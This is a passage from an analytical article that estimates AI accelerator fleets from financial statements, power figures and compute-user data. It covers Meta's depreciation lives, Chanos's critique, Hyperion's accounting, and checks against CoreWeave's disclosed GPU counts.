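implied life = average depreciable gross balance ÷ yearly depreciation

The depreciable balance leaves out land and construction in progress, because companies charge no depreciation on either.

Meta's 2025 depreciation charge for servers has to be estimated. Depreciation on its other property was $1.21 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At about $1.25 billion a quarter, other property accounts for $5.0 billion of the year's $18.3 billion in depreciation, which leaves $13.3 billion for servers and network equipment. Dividing the average of the opening and closing server balances, $83.2 billion, by $13.3 billion gives an implied life of 6.3 years.

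Dividing the average of Meta's opening and closing equipment balances by the year's depreciation gives a useful life of just over six years, longer than the 5.5 years in Meta's policy. Rapid growth may explain the difference. The average is accurate only if equipment arrived evenly through the year, and Meta's balance grew by 43%. Using the opening balance instead gives 5.1 years, and using the closing balance gives 7.4.

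The timing matters less over a shorter period. For the first quarter of 2026, the average server balance was $102.0 billion and four times the quarter's depreciation was $17.5 billion, which implies a useful life of 5.8 years. Meta's capex was 76% higher in the third quarter than in the first, based on the figure in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), so a full-year ratio for 2026 will be hard to interpret.

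Fully depreciated equipment also lengthens the implied life, because it stays in the gross balance but no longer adds to the yearly depreciation charge. Suppose a company owns two $40,000 accelerators and assumes a six-year life. One is a year old and the other is eight years old but still running. The gross balance is $80,000 and the yearly charge is $6,667, so the implied life is 12 years, twice the life the company assumes.

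Expected resale value also lengthens the implied life. If a company expects to sell a $40,000 accelerator for $10,000 after three years, it charges $10,000 a year in depreciation. Dividing the cost by that charge gives an implied life of four years instead of three. The ratio also depends on straight-line depreciation. A company that charged more in the early years would seem to have shorter-lived equipment whenever its fleet was young.

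### Jim Chanos's 12 years

In July 2025, the investor Jim Chanos, who bets on falling share prices, used a version of this ratio to criticize Meta. Benzinga's *Meta's $210 Billion Tech Stack May Be Masking A Harsh Truth* (2025) reports that he cited a depreciable base of $210 billion at the end of June and a useful life of 11 to 12 years. Chanos argued that if GPUs last two or three years, Meta had materially overstated most of its profits.

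Meta was already depreciating most of its servers over 5.5 years. The $210 billion appears to be the gross cost of all Meta's property, which rose from $164.7 billion at the start of 2025 to $233.7 billion at the end. Dividing $210 billion by four times the second quarter's depreciation of $4.28 billion gives 12.3 years, close to Chanos's upper figure. But the total includes land, construction in progress, and buildings, and companies depreciate buildings over much longer periods than servers.

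Removing them brings the ratio down by almost half:

| Property included | Average balance | Yearly depreciation | Implied life |
|---|---|---|---|
| All property, 2025 | $199.2bn | $18.3bn | 10.9 years |
| Without land and construction in progress, 2025 | $157.4bn | $18.3bn | 8.6 years |
| Servers and network equipment, 2025 | $83.2bn | $13.3bn | 6.3 years |
| Servers and network equipment, first quarter of 2026, at a yearly rate | $102.0bn | $17.5bn | 5.8 years |

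The distortion grows when a company builds quickly, because its construction in progress increases. Alphabet's property table makes part of the mistake easier to avoid because it lists property not yet in service separately. edgar.tools shows a subtotal of $266.5 billion for property in service at the end of 2025 and $78.6 billion for property not yet in service. The subtotal still includes buildings and land.

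The mistaken ratio affects the claim about profits, though it leaves open how long GPUs last. Depreciating Meta's average server balance over 2.5 years would have produced a charge of at most about $33 billion in 2025, about $20 billion more than the estimated charge. The increase would have been at most 24% of Meta's $83.3 billion operating income that year, which is a large share but far from most of it.

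### The same chips with a smaller charge

A company can change its depreciation without touching its hardware. As Parker explains in *The Useful Life Question*, American rules treat a new useful life as a change of estimate. The company applies it only from the current period onward and does not restate earlier years. It spreads whatever book value remains over the remaining years of the new life:

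new yearly charge = remaining book value ÷ (new life − age)

The effect of a longer useful life depends on the equipment's age. The table shows this effect for a $40,000 accelerator when the company extends its life from 5 years to 5.5, as Meta did for some of its servers in January 2025.

| Age at the change | Remaining book value | Old yearly charge | New yearly charge | Reduction | Cost ÷ new charge |
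|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | $40,000 | $8,000 | $7,273 | 9% | 5.5 years |
| 1 year | $32,000 | $8,000 | $7,111 | 11% | 5.6 years |
| 2 years | $24,000 | $8,000 | $6,857 | 14% | 5.8 years |
| 3 years | $16,000 | $8,000 | $6,400 | 20% | 6.3 years |
| 4 years | $8,000 | $8,000 | $5,333 | 33% | 7.5 years |

An analyst who read depreciation as a measure of working equipment would think a third of the four-year-old chips had disappeared. The last column also helps explain why Meta's implied life for 2025 was longer than 5.5 years. After the change, the depreciation charge on older equipment was unusually small relative to its cost. By early 2026, newer equipment made up more of the balance, and the implied life had moved closer to 5.5 years.

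The total effect is hard to estimate without the company's own figures. When Meta (2025) announced the change, it expected depreciation for the year to fall by about $2.9 billion, and Hudson Labs quotes a final figure of $2.92 billion from the annual report. Dividing the opening server balance of $68.4 billion by 5 and then by 5.5 gives a difference of only $1.2 billion. Part of the gap comes from larger reductions on older equipment. Meta's earlier policy was also a range of four to five years, so the assumed useful life of some equipment rose by as much as a year and a half.

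Companies have to disclose how much a change like this affects the current period if the amount is material, so an analyst can add it back:

depreciation on the old life = reported depreciation + disclosed effect + adjustment for new equipment

The adjustment is needed because Meta's $2.92 billion covers only equipment that was in service at the end of 2024. Equipment that arrived in 2025 also received the longer life. If $33.9 billion arrived evenly, it was in service for half the year on average, and the adjustment from a five-year life is:

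$33.9bn × ½ × (1/5 − 1/5.5) ≈ $0.3bn

Meta's server depreciation would therefore have been about $16.5 billion (13.3 + 2.9 + 0.3) under the old useful lives. Dividing the average balance by this amount gives an implied life of 5.0 years, at the top of Meta's old range. The agreement suggests that the $13.3 billion estimate of server depreciation is about right.

A company's forecast of how much a longer useful life will reduce depreciation is less reliable than the figure in its next annual report. According to Parker, Alphabet expected its 2023 extension of useful lives to reduce depreciation by $3.4 billion, but the actual reduction was $3.9 billion.

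The correction becomes harder after the first year. The company still charges the full cost of its equipment in the end, so lower depreciation now means higher depreciation later. Depreciation on the three-year-old accelerator in the table is $1,600 lower in each of the next two years, then $3,200 higher in the half-year after its old schedule would have ended. American rules require the company to disclose only the effect on the current period, and it might not report the later increase separately. Comparing periods that use the same useful life, such as Meta's first quarters of 2025 and 2026, which both use 5.5 years, avoids most of the problem.

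### How old are Meta's servers?

Accumulated depreciation also gives a rough measure of age:

approximate average age = accumulated depreciation ÷ yearly depreciation

For all of Meta's property at the end of 2025, the formula gives an average age of 3.1 years (57.3 ÷ 18.3). It cannot give the age of the servers alone, because Meta does not divide its accumulated depreciation between servers and buildings.

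Growth makes the estimated average age too high. Suppose a company has one $40,000 accelerator that is two years old, and it installs nine more on the last day of the year. Accumulated depreciation is $13,333 and the year's charge is $6,667, so the formula gives an age of two years. The true average is about ten weeks. Using four times the latest quarter's depreciation as the annual charge reduces this error. For Meta at the end of March 2026, that gives 61.5 ÷ 22.7, or 2.7 years.

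Equipment that is fully depreciated but still in use usually raises the result too, because it keeps its accumulated depreciation but adds nothing to the yearly charge. In the earlier example of a one-year-old accelerator and an eight-year-old one, the formula gives seven years, while the true average is 4.5 years.

A series of past balances works better for servers. Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment* lists Meta's server balance for each year from 2020 to 2024, starting with $20.5 billion at the end of 2020. If Meta retired all of that equipment in equal amounts over the next five years, it retired $4.1 billion a year, close to the estimate of $4.3 billion for 2025. Each year's additions are then the growth in the balance plus $4.1 billion.

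| Year entered service | Growth in balance | Estimated additions | Average age at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $5.0bn | $9.1bn | 4.5 years |
| 2022 | $8.7bn | $12.9bn | 3.5 years |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | $16.6bn | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | $21.6bn | $25.7bn | 1.5 years |
| 2025 | $29.6bn | $33.8bn | 0.5 years |

Weighted by cost, the average age is 1.9 years. If Meta had instead retired nothing since 2020, and its oldest equipment had entered service in mid-2019 on average, the figure would be 2.7 years. The true age is probably nearer to 1.9, because Meta's accumulated depreciation shows it did retire equipment. Its accelerators are probably younger than its servers as a whole, since AI took a growing share of spending over this period.

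The same table can be used to estimate part of Meta's fleet. Equipment from 2024 and 2025 had cost about $59 billion. If 70% of that was spent on accelerator systems, at $45,000–50,000 per accelerator including networking, Meta had about 830,000–920,000 accelerators from those two years in service. This estimate leaves out older chips, leased equipment and chips not yet installed. The 70% share may also be too high for 2024, in which case the estimate is too high.

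### One life for a whole server

The server line contains parts that wear out or become outdated at different rates. American rules let a company depreciate all of these parts on one schedule, while the international standard IAS 16 requires a separate schedule for each significant part. Cooper gives the example of an aircraft, whose frame and engines may have different useful lives.

Suppose a system costs $45,000 per accelerator. The accelerator accounts for $30,000 and lasts four years, while racks, power and cooling equipment account for the other $15,000 and last ten. A company that depreciates them separately charges $7,500 + $1,500, or $9,000 a year. A company that uses a single life of six years for the whole system charges $7,500 a year. When the second company replaces the accelerator after four years, it must expense the $10,000 it has not yet depreciated, less any resale value.

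The hardware is the same, but the company that uses a single useful life reports lower costs for four years and then a sudden loss. Cooper considers this a more serious problem than the companies' choice of useful lives, which he does not find unreasonable. He argues that early depreciation on AI equipment may well be lower than it would be under separate schedules, even if managers estimate useful lives honestly.

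Separate schedules would not be enough for an outsider if the company still published only one total. The implied life would then be a blend:

implied life = total cost ÷ sum of (cost of each part ÷ its life)

In the example the ratio is 45,000 ÷ 9,000, or five years, which is the life of neither part. An analyst who used it to predict retirements would assume the accelerators stay in service a year longer than they do. With a single schedule, the ratio would be six years and the error would be two. Meta's figure of 5.8 years is therefore weak evidence of how long it will keep its accelerators, which are reported on the same line as ordinary servers and network equipment.

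### Rajgopal's fleet table

Balance-sheet estimates measure a fleet by its monetary value. In November 2026, Rajgopal instead used public data to reconstruct what Meta's fleet of AI chips looked like, and set out the assumptions in a spreadsheet. Rajgopal chose Meta because it does not rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its accounts easier to read, and because it has disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it has.

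Rajgopal wanted to separate three questions that the depreciation debate tends to mix together: whether Meta spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up with competitors, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. The age of Meta's chips is relevant to all three questions but isn't enough to answer any of them. An old chip that still runs does not prove that Meta chose the right useful life, and a company that replaces its chips quickly may be discarding ones that still have value.

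Original cost is of limited use for these questions. It is more useful for counting chips, because auditors check it and outsiders can compare it with the cash a company spent. Outsiders still need to know what the company bought and when.

Rajgopal therefore argues that Meta should publish a fleet table that investors can audit. The most useful version for estimating capacity would list accelerators by model and year of purchase, with the number in service, their original cost and the number retired. These figures would replace the weakest assumptions in the calculations for Meta. Raising only the assumed share of new equipment that consists of accelerator systems from 60% to 80% increases the estimate of accelerators that entered service in 2025 from about 410,000 to 540,000.

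## Which of the chips are in service, and who controls them?

Analysts can use a company's capital spending and server balances, along with chip sellers' revenue, to estimate how many accelerators it has bought. But some of those chips may still be in a server factory or an unfinished building, and the company may rent out many of the others. The table shows four easily confused counts for Google at the end of 2025, using estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

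| Count | What it includes | Google, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | Chips whose makers have recorded the sale | 5.0 million H100e |
| Delivered | Chips that have reached Google's data centers | No separate estimate |
| In service | Chips that have power and can do work | 3.4 million H100e |
| Available to Google DeepMind | Working chips that Google's AI lab can use | 1.6 million H100e |

An analyst who used the first figure for Google DeepMind would overstate its computing power about threefold.

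The total of 5.0 million is close to the 5.3 million calculated earlier from older data, but the mix of chips is different. Epoch AI now estimates that Google has 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.7 million of TPUs, so the earlier figure of 2.2 million for Nvidia chips was probably too high.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a working chip

Nvidia may record the sale of a GPU when the chip reaches a server assembler such as Foxconn. The GPU cannot do any work until a cloud company receives the finished rack and connects it to power, cooling and the network.

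Companies publish little about how long this takes. The best evidence comes from the neocloud CoreWeave, which reported about three months between the delivery of hardware and the first income from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". CoreWeave's delay was about five weeks by the end of that year, counted from Nvidia's sale. For other companies, Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value.

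The effect of a lag depends on how fast the fleet is growing:

share in service = fleet one lag ago ÷ fleet now

If a fleet grows steadily by a factor of G each year and chips enter service after a lag of L years, the share in service is G^(−L). During 2025, Google's fleet grew from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e, a factor of 3.7. Meta's grew from 0.83 million to 2.31 million, a factor of 2.8.

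| Lag | Google, in service | Meta, in service |
|---|---|---|
| Five weeks | 88%, or 4.4 million H100e | 91%, or 2.1 million H100e |
| One quarter | 72%, or 3.6 million | 77%, or 1.8 million |
| Two quarters | 52%, or 2.6 million | 60%, or 1.4 million |

Epoch AI applies the lag to each company's estimated purchases over time instead of assuming steady growth. Its medians are slightly below the middle row, at 3.4 million H100e for Google and 1.7 million for Meta. If Google installed chips as fast as CoreWeave did in late 2025, it had about 1 million more H100e in service than Epoch's median. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025 and, assuming a one-quarter lag, that about 16 million were working.

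Applying a single average lag between sale and service tends to undercount the chips in service, because some chips enter service much sooner than others. Suppose total sales to date triple in a year, from 1 million chips to 3 million, and one-third of all chips enter service immediately while the rest do so a year after sale. At the end of the year, 1.67 million are in service. Applying the average lag of eight months to every chip gives only 1.44 million.

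Power shortages lengthen the lag because a company can receive chips that it has no electricity to run. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the other computing equipment, so a 100-megawatt data center can run about 48,000 of them. If the power company supplies only half the electricity on time, about 24,000 GPUs cannot run until the rest arrives. At $45,000 each, that is about $1.1 billion of equipment that the company has bought but not yet begun to depreciate.

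CoreWeave had a delay of this kind at a data center in Denton, Texas, that it was equipping for OpenAI. The site had only a few racks in November 2025 but more than 16,000 GPUs by the end of December, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). Storms had held up construction, and Blockspace's *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* adds that a transformer fire may have contributed. CoreWeave cut its 2025 capex forecast from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion and moved most of the remaining spending to early 2026. The delay therefore lowered both its 2025 capex and the number of chips in service.

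SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), avoided much of the wait for electricity by generating its own. Its share-offering document, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), reports that the company brought the first cluster of its Colossus data center online in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center, though for the first Colossus it converted an existing factory.

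Analysts can sometimes rule out a large backlog of uninstalled chips after the fact. Epoch AI argues that if buyers could not install their chips for a long time, they would eventually order fewer. Nvidia's rapid growth through October 2026 therefore suggests that no severe backlog existed earlier in the year. This evidence is weaker for the most recent quarter, since companies may stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply. In early 2025, overheating delayed many GB200 racks for months after cloud companies had received them.

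### How much each developer can use

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts would reveal little about their chips, because cloud companies own nearly all of the capacity they use. Alphabet's and Meta's accounts include the chips that Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use, but also many that those labs cannot use.

In September 2026, Epoch AI launched the AI Chip Users explorer, a data tool that estimates who uses AI chips rather than who owns them. It counts the capacity available to a developer for research, training and inference (running finished models for users), even if some of the chips are sometimes idle. The figures below are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

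| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

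The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or about 38% of the 16 million in service worldwide. The documentation gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

The OpenAI estimate starts from electricity. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts power into computing:

H100e = megawatts of computing equipment × H100e per megawatt

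An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and network's power, so a megawatt can run about 690 of them. A megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch assumes OpenAI has the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, which gives roughly three Hoppers for every two Blackwells and about 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives about 1.8 million H100e.

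Epoch's median is slightly lower, partly because Epoch sees a 10% chance that OpenAI's figure includes cooling and other power used by the buildings. A longer installation lag would lower the total, because fewer Blackwells would have reached OpenAI by December. If all of the chips had been Hoppers, the total would be 1.3 million.

Cloud spending provides a check:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

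OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch uses these totals to estimate OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of 2025, and from that rate estimates a capacity of 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

The spending method needs new prices for 2026. Google's deal with SpaceX covers 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month. Epoch presumes these are Blackwells worth about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Long contracts cost $1.30–1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025. Using those prices to estimate capacity from Google's payments would give 790,000–970,000 H100e, about three times too many. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and the capacity this buys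 depends on how much of it goes to contracts signed at older prices.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this powered Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Blackwells, and converts the total to computing capacity at 865 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI may have been biased about a rival, and its estimate looks high compared with spending. The memo's figure is about three-quarters of OpenAI's own power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. Amazon's two Project Rainier sites support a high figure, since Epoch thinks they gave Anthropic 500,000–700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, in addition to the TPUs and Nvidia GPUs that it rents.

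Epoch's total for OpenAI leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own customers, and OpenAI's power figures probably do too. OpenAI did not pay for this computing, and before 2026 it recorded only 20% of the revenue from it. Since April 2026 it has received no share of that revenue. Including these chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, or 435,000 H100e.

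Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the computing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its models, and it records all the revenue. Epoch therefore includes this computing, which made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. By the median estimates, OpenAI had 46% more computing power than Anthropic, but the lead could be as large as 83% if OpenAI's total also included the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models.

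For Google DeepMind, Epoch has to divide Google's working chips among their users. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch assumes that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other:

0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

Applying this to 3.42 million H100e gives about 1.6 million. The cloud share comes from Google, but Epoch says the other two percentages involve significant guesswork. Meta's AI lab competes for chips with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch estimates that the lab gets about half of Meta's working chips, with a range from one-third to four-fifths.

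### Rented capacity

Cloud computing bought as a service is less visible in a company's accounts than a lease. The company normally records only an expense as it uses the service. Like an operating lease, the contract adds nothing to its capex or property balance.

Chips covered by a signed contract may not be available yet. In September 2025, Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion for computing through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's accounts give an upper bound on how much Meta was using in early 2026. CoreWeave's two largest customers provided 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in first-quarter revenue, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Epoch AI concludes that the two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta paid at most $200 million that quarter, or $800 million a year. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price Epoch uses for Meta's contracts, that would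 pay for at most about 68,000 H100e.

A cloud company's filings can thus reveal something about customers that publish little themselves. CoreWeave disclosed that OpenAI signed $22 billion of contracts with it in 2025. Nvidia reported that one "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue by buying services from Nvidia's customers.

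SpaceX disclosed one of Anthropic's largest contracts in its offering documents. Under the terms quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, with a lower rate in May and June 2026. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. The payments would total about $45 billion over three years, but only $3.75 billion over a three-month notice period. An analyst who treated the full amount as a firm commitment could overstate how much capacity Anthropic is sure to keep.

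In the same documents, SpaceX reports that its own equipment at the two Colossus data centers provides about 1.0 gigawatt of computing power. Its AI capex rose from $5.6 billion in 2024 to $12.7 billion in 2025, and was $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also cites a $1.67 billion increase in SpaceX's GPU depreciation for 2025. None of the five hyperscalers reports GPU depreciation separately.

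Some of SpaceX's chips stayed in its accounts after it sold them. In November 2025, a subsidiary sold AI equipment and leased it back. Because the lease would have counted as a finance lease, accounting rules did not allow SpaceX to treat the deal as a sale, so it kept the equipment on its balance sheet and recorded about $4.5 billion of debt. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* reports that SpaceX owes more than $20 billion under AI equipment leases to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. Some of that total comes from deals like the November one, where the equipment is already on SpaceX's balance sheet, so an analyst who added the full amount to SpaceX's property balance would count some equipment twice.

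### Meta's Hyperion venture

A company can also move a data center into a joint venture. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that a venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would develop and own Hyperion, Meta's large data center campus in Louisiana. The Blue Owl funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta manages the construction and the property, and will occupy the campus. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), a special guarantee from Meta helped attract lenders. The holding company for Blue Owl's stake then sold $27.3 billion of bonds.

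Meta must include this debt and the campus on its balance sheet if it controls the venture. The venture is a variable interest entity, so voting rights alone do not determine who controls it. A company must include such an entity in its own accounts if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and also stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant. Meta concluded that it did not meet both conditions and left the venture out.

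Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), accepted this but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for material questions that required especially difficult judgment. *Beyond the hype*, by deepquarry and McKenna, quotes EY's explanation from Meta's annual report that the hard part was identifying the activities that matter most to the venture's performance and assessing whether Meta had the power to direct them.

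Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal called the note a red flag. In an extract published in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* (2026), he argues that the venture's success will depend on Meta's decisions and expertise, since Meta knows how to run AI data centers and Blue Owl is a financier. deepquarry and McKenna take no position on whether Meta's accounting is right, but they warn against treating a critical audit matter as evidence of aggressive accounting. IFR's *Hyperion irony designed for invisibility now on everyone's radar* (2026) criticizes the deal but acknowledges that EY gave Meta an unqualified opinion. The note is good evidence that the judgment was difficult, but not that Meta got it wrong.

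Whether Meta must include the venture in its accounts greatly affects its reported debt but barely affects the computing power it can use. The venture seems to own the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, while Meta fills them with chips. If Meta had to include a finished $27 billion campus in its accounts, its property balance would jump without any increase in accelerators. Dividing that $27 billion by Meta's 2025 ratio of $107,000 of capex per accelerator would therefore overstate its chip count by about 250,000.

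Leaving the venture out causes the opposite error. Suppose a company needs $60 billion of servers and $40 billion of buildings in one year, and a venture pays for $27 billion of the buildings. The company's capex falls to $73 billion, of which servers make up 82%. An analyst who still assumed that 60% went to servers would estimate $43.8 billion of server spending and miss 27% of the chips.

In 2026, Meta announced a venture with the investment company BlackRock for a data center in El Paso, Texas, using the same structure and 80/20 split. Meta will contribute about $2.3 billion of land and unfinished construction. It will initially lease the whole campus for four years, with options to extend the lease to 20 years. American accounting rules count an extension in the lease liability only if the company is reasonably certain to use it. Meta's balance sheet may therefore show only four years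 of rent, even though Meta could occupy the campus for 20.

### Counting one chip twice

A rented accelerator can be counted as its owner's asset or as its tenant's capacity, but adding the two counts together includes it twice. In mid-2026, SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus and Colossus II, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic was renting all of the first Colossus, about 280,000 H100e. The table leaves out whatever Anthropic rented at Colossus II.

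| Company | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1.40 million H100e | 1.12 million H100e |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0.28 million |
| Total | 1.40 million | 1.40 million |

Each column gives the right total. Adding SpaceX's chips by owner to Anthropic's by user gives 1.68 million, which is 20% too many.

Some chips pass through more than two companies. At the delayed site in Texas, Core Scientific provides the building, CoreWeave installs the GPUs and OpenAI uses them, so all three could include the same 16,000 GPUs in their stated capacity. Microsoft also rents computing from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. In its ownership data, Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company, and chips in joint ventures such as Hyperion under the technology company, even though investors own part of those ventures. In its data on users, it subtracts whatever a parent company rents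 to outsiders.

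## How accurate are the estimates where they can be checked?

No hyperscaler publishes a count of its accelerators, so outsiders cannot check most estimates directly. The best exception is the neocloud CoreWeave, which described its fleet to investors when it went public in March 2025. According to its *Prospectus*, its 32 data centers were running more than 250,000 GPUs on more than 360 megawatts of active power at the end of 2024. CoreWeave counts only data centers that are receiving power, so the figure should exclude chips in storage. CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1* gives the earlier counts: 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 17,000 GPUs and 10 megawatts a year before that. Most of the 250,000 GPUs were Hoppers.

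CoreWeave's audited accounts give the cost of its equipment on the same date, so an analyst can test the methods by comparing their estimates with the known count.

### What a working GPU cost CoreWeave

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* puts the original cost of its technology equipment at $9,146 million at the end of 2024. The cost per installed GPU was therefore:

$9,146 million ÷ 250,000 ≈ $36,600

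This average includes older, cheaper cards. If all 17,000 GPUs from 2022 were still running and had cost almost nothing, the other 233,000 would have cost about $39,300 each.

The Nvidia prices discussed earlier give a similar result without using CoreWeave's accounts. Jensen Huang's totals work out to about $25,000 per Hopper. The rest of the server adds about 38%, or $9,500, and Nvidia's networking revenue at the time adds about $5,500 per GPU. The total is $40,000, which is 9% above CoreWeave's average and very close to the average without the older cards.

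Another outside estimate was less accurate. The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* valued the GPUs at about $7.5 billion and the complete systems at around $15 billion, or $60,000 per GPU. CoreWeave's technology equipment had cost $9.1 billion, and all of its property, including unfinished projects, had cost $12.9 billion. An analyst who divided the $9.1 billion by $60,000 would have estimated 152,000 GPUs, 39% too few.

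### Counting from capital spending alone

The table compares the growth in CoreWeave's disclosed count with an estimate made by dividing the company's cash purchases of property and equipment by the outside price of $40,000.

| Period | Cash purchases | Estimated GPUs | Growth in disclosed count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.9bn | 74,000 | 36,000 | +104% |
| 2024 | $8.7bn | 218,000 | 197,000 | +10% |
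| Both years | $11.6bn | 291,000 | 233,000 | +25% |

Retirements explain a little of the error for 2023, since CoreWeave may have added more GPUs than the net growth shows. Most of the two-year error comes from equipment and facilities that were not yet in service, which had cost $3.2 billion by the end of 2024. Subtracting that amount and adding $0.9 billion of purchases not yet paid for leaves $9.3 billion, enough for 233,000 GPUs. The exact match is partly luck, because about $0.5 billion of the property in service was software and data center fittings.

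CoreWeave is an easy case because it leases most of its buildings and rents out little besides GPUs. Technology equipment therefore made up 94% of its property in service. If CoreWeave's 2024 spending were split using the middle shares for Meta, with 60% going to servers and 70% of that to accelerator systems, the estimate would be only 91,000 GPUs, less than half of the real increase. CoreWeave's accounts therefore support the price used in the capex method, but they do not test the two spending shares, which are the hardest inputs to estimate for a hyperscaler.

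### Counting from power

CoreWeave's annual report for 2025 lists more than 850 megawatts of active power but gives no GPU count. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the count from the power, much like the earlier estimate for OpenAI. Its figure of about 1,454 watts per H100 comes from hardware specifications, so it can be tested against GPU counts from the years when they were disclosed.

| End of year | Active power | Disclosed GPUs | Power ÷ 1,454 watts | Error |
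|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 MW | 17,000 | 6,900 | −60% |
| 2023 | 70 MW | 53,000 | 48,100 | −9% |
| 2024 | 360 MW | 250,000 | 247,600 | −1% |

Estimating CoreWeave's GPU count from its power use fails for 2022, when the company ran many smaller cards and used only about 590 watts per GPU. By 2024 nearly the whole fleet was Hopper GPUs, and the error almost disappeared. The accuracy of a power-based count therefore depends on how well the analyst knows which chips are using the power.

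CoreWeave's chip mix is less certain for 2025, when it added 490 megawatts and installed three generations of chip. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought Hoppers and Blackwells in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, with a short delay for installation. It allows 1,472 watts for each Hopper, 2,080 for each B200 and 2,258 for each B300. This gives an estimate of about 247,000 new GPUs, bringing the total in service to about 497,000, or 781,000 H100e.

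Epoch AI's 90% range for the new GPUs is narrow, from 237,000 to 258,000. It allows for errors in Nvidia's sales mix, the installation delay and the power per Blackwell, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave bought a different mix from Nvidia's other customers. The same 490 megawatts could run 333,000 Hoppers or 217,000 B300s. CoreWeave says it was the first cloud provider to offer Nvidia's GB200 racks, so it may well have bought a larger share of Blackwells than average. If all the new chips had been B200s, only 236,000 would have been added, but they would provide about 590,000 H100e, well above Epoch AI's range of 508,000 to 556,000 for the year's additions.

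Adding 247,000 to the earlier 250,000 also assumes that CoreWeave retired no GPUs in 2025. The accounts support this. Accumulated depreciation rose by $2.42 billion, almost exactly as much as the year's depreciation charge on property, so CoreWeave removed hardly any equipment from its books.

### Three checks on the 2025 figure

The property accounts provide a check that does not depend on power. A reasonable price for the year's mix of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs is $45,000–50,000 each, including networking.

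| Amount divided | 2025 | GPUs at $50,000 | GPUs at $45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash purchases of property | $10.3bn | 206,000 | 229,000 |
| Growth in technology equipment | $11.8bn | 235,000 | 261,000 |
| Growth in all property | $21.1bn | 421,000 | 468,000 |

The growth in technology equipment gives a range centered almost exactly on Epoch AI's figure of 247,000. This agreement is good evidence for the estimate because one calculation starts from megawatts and the other from dollars.

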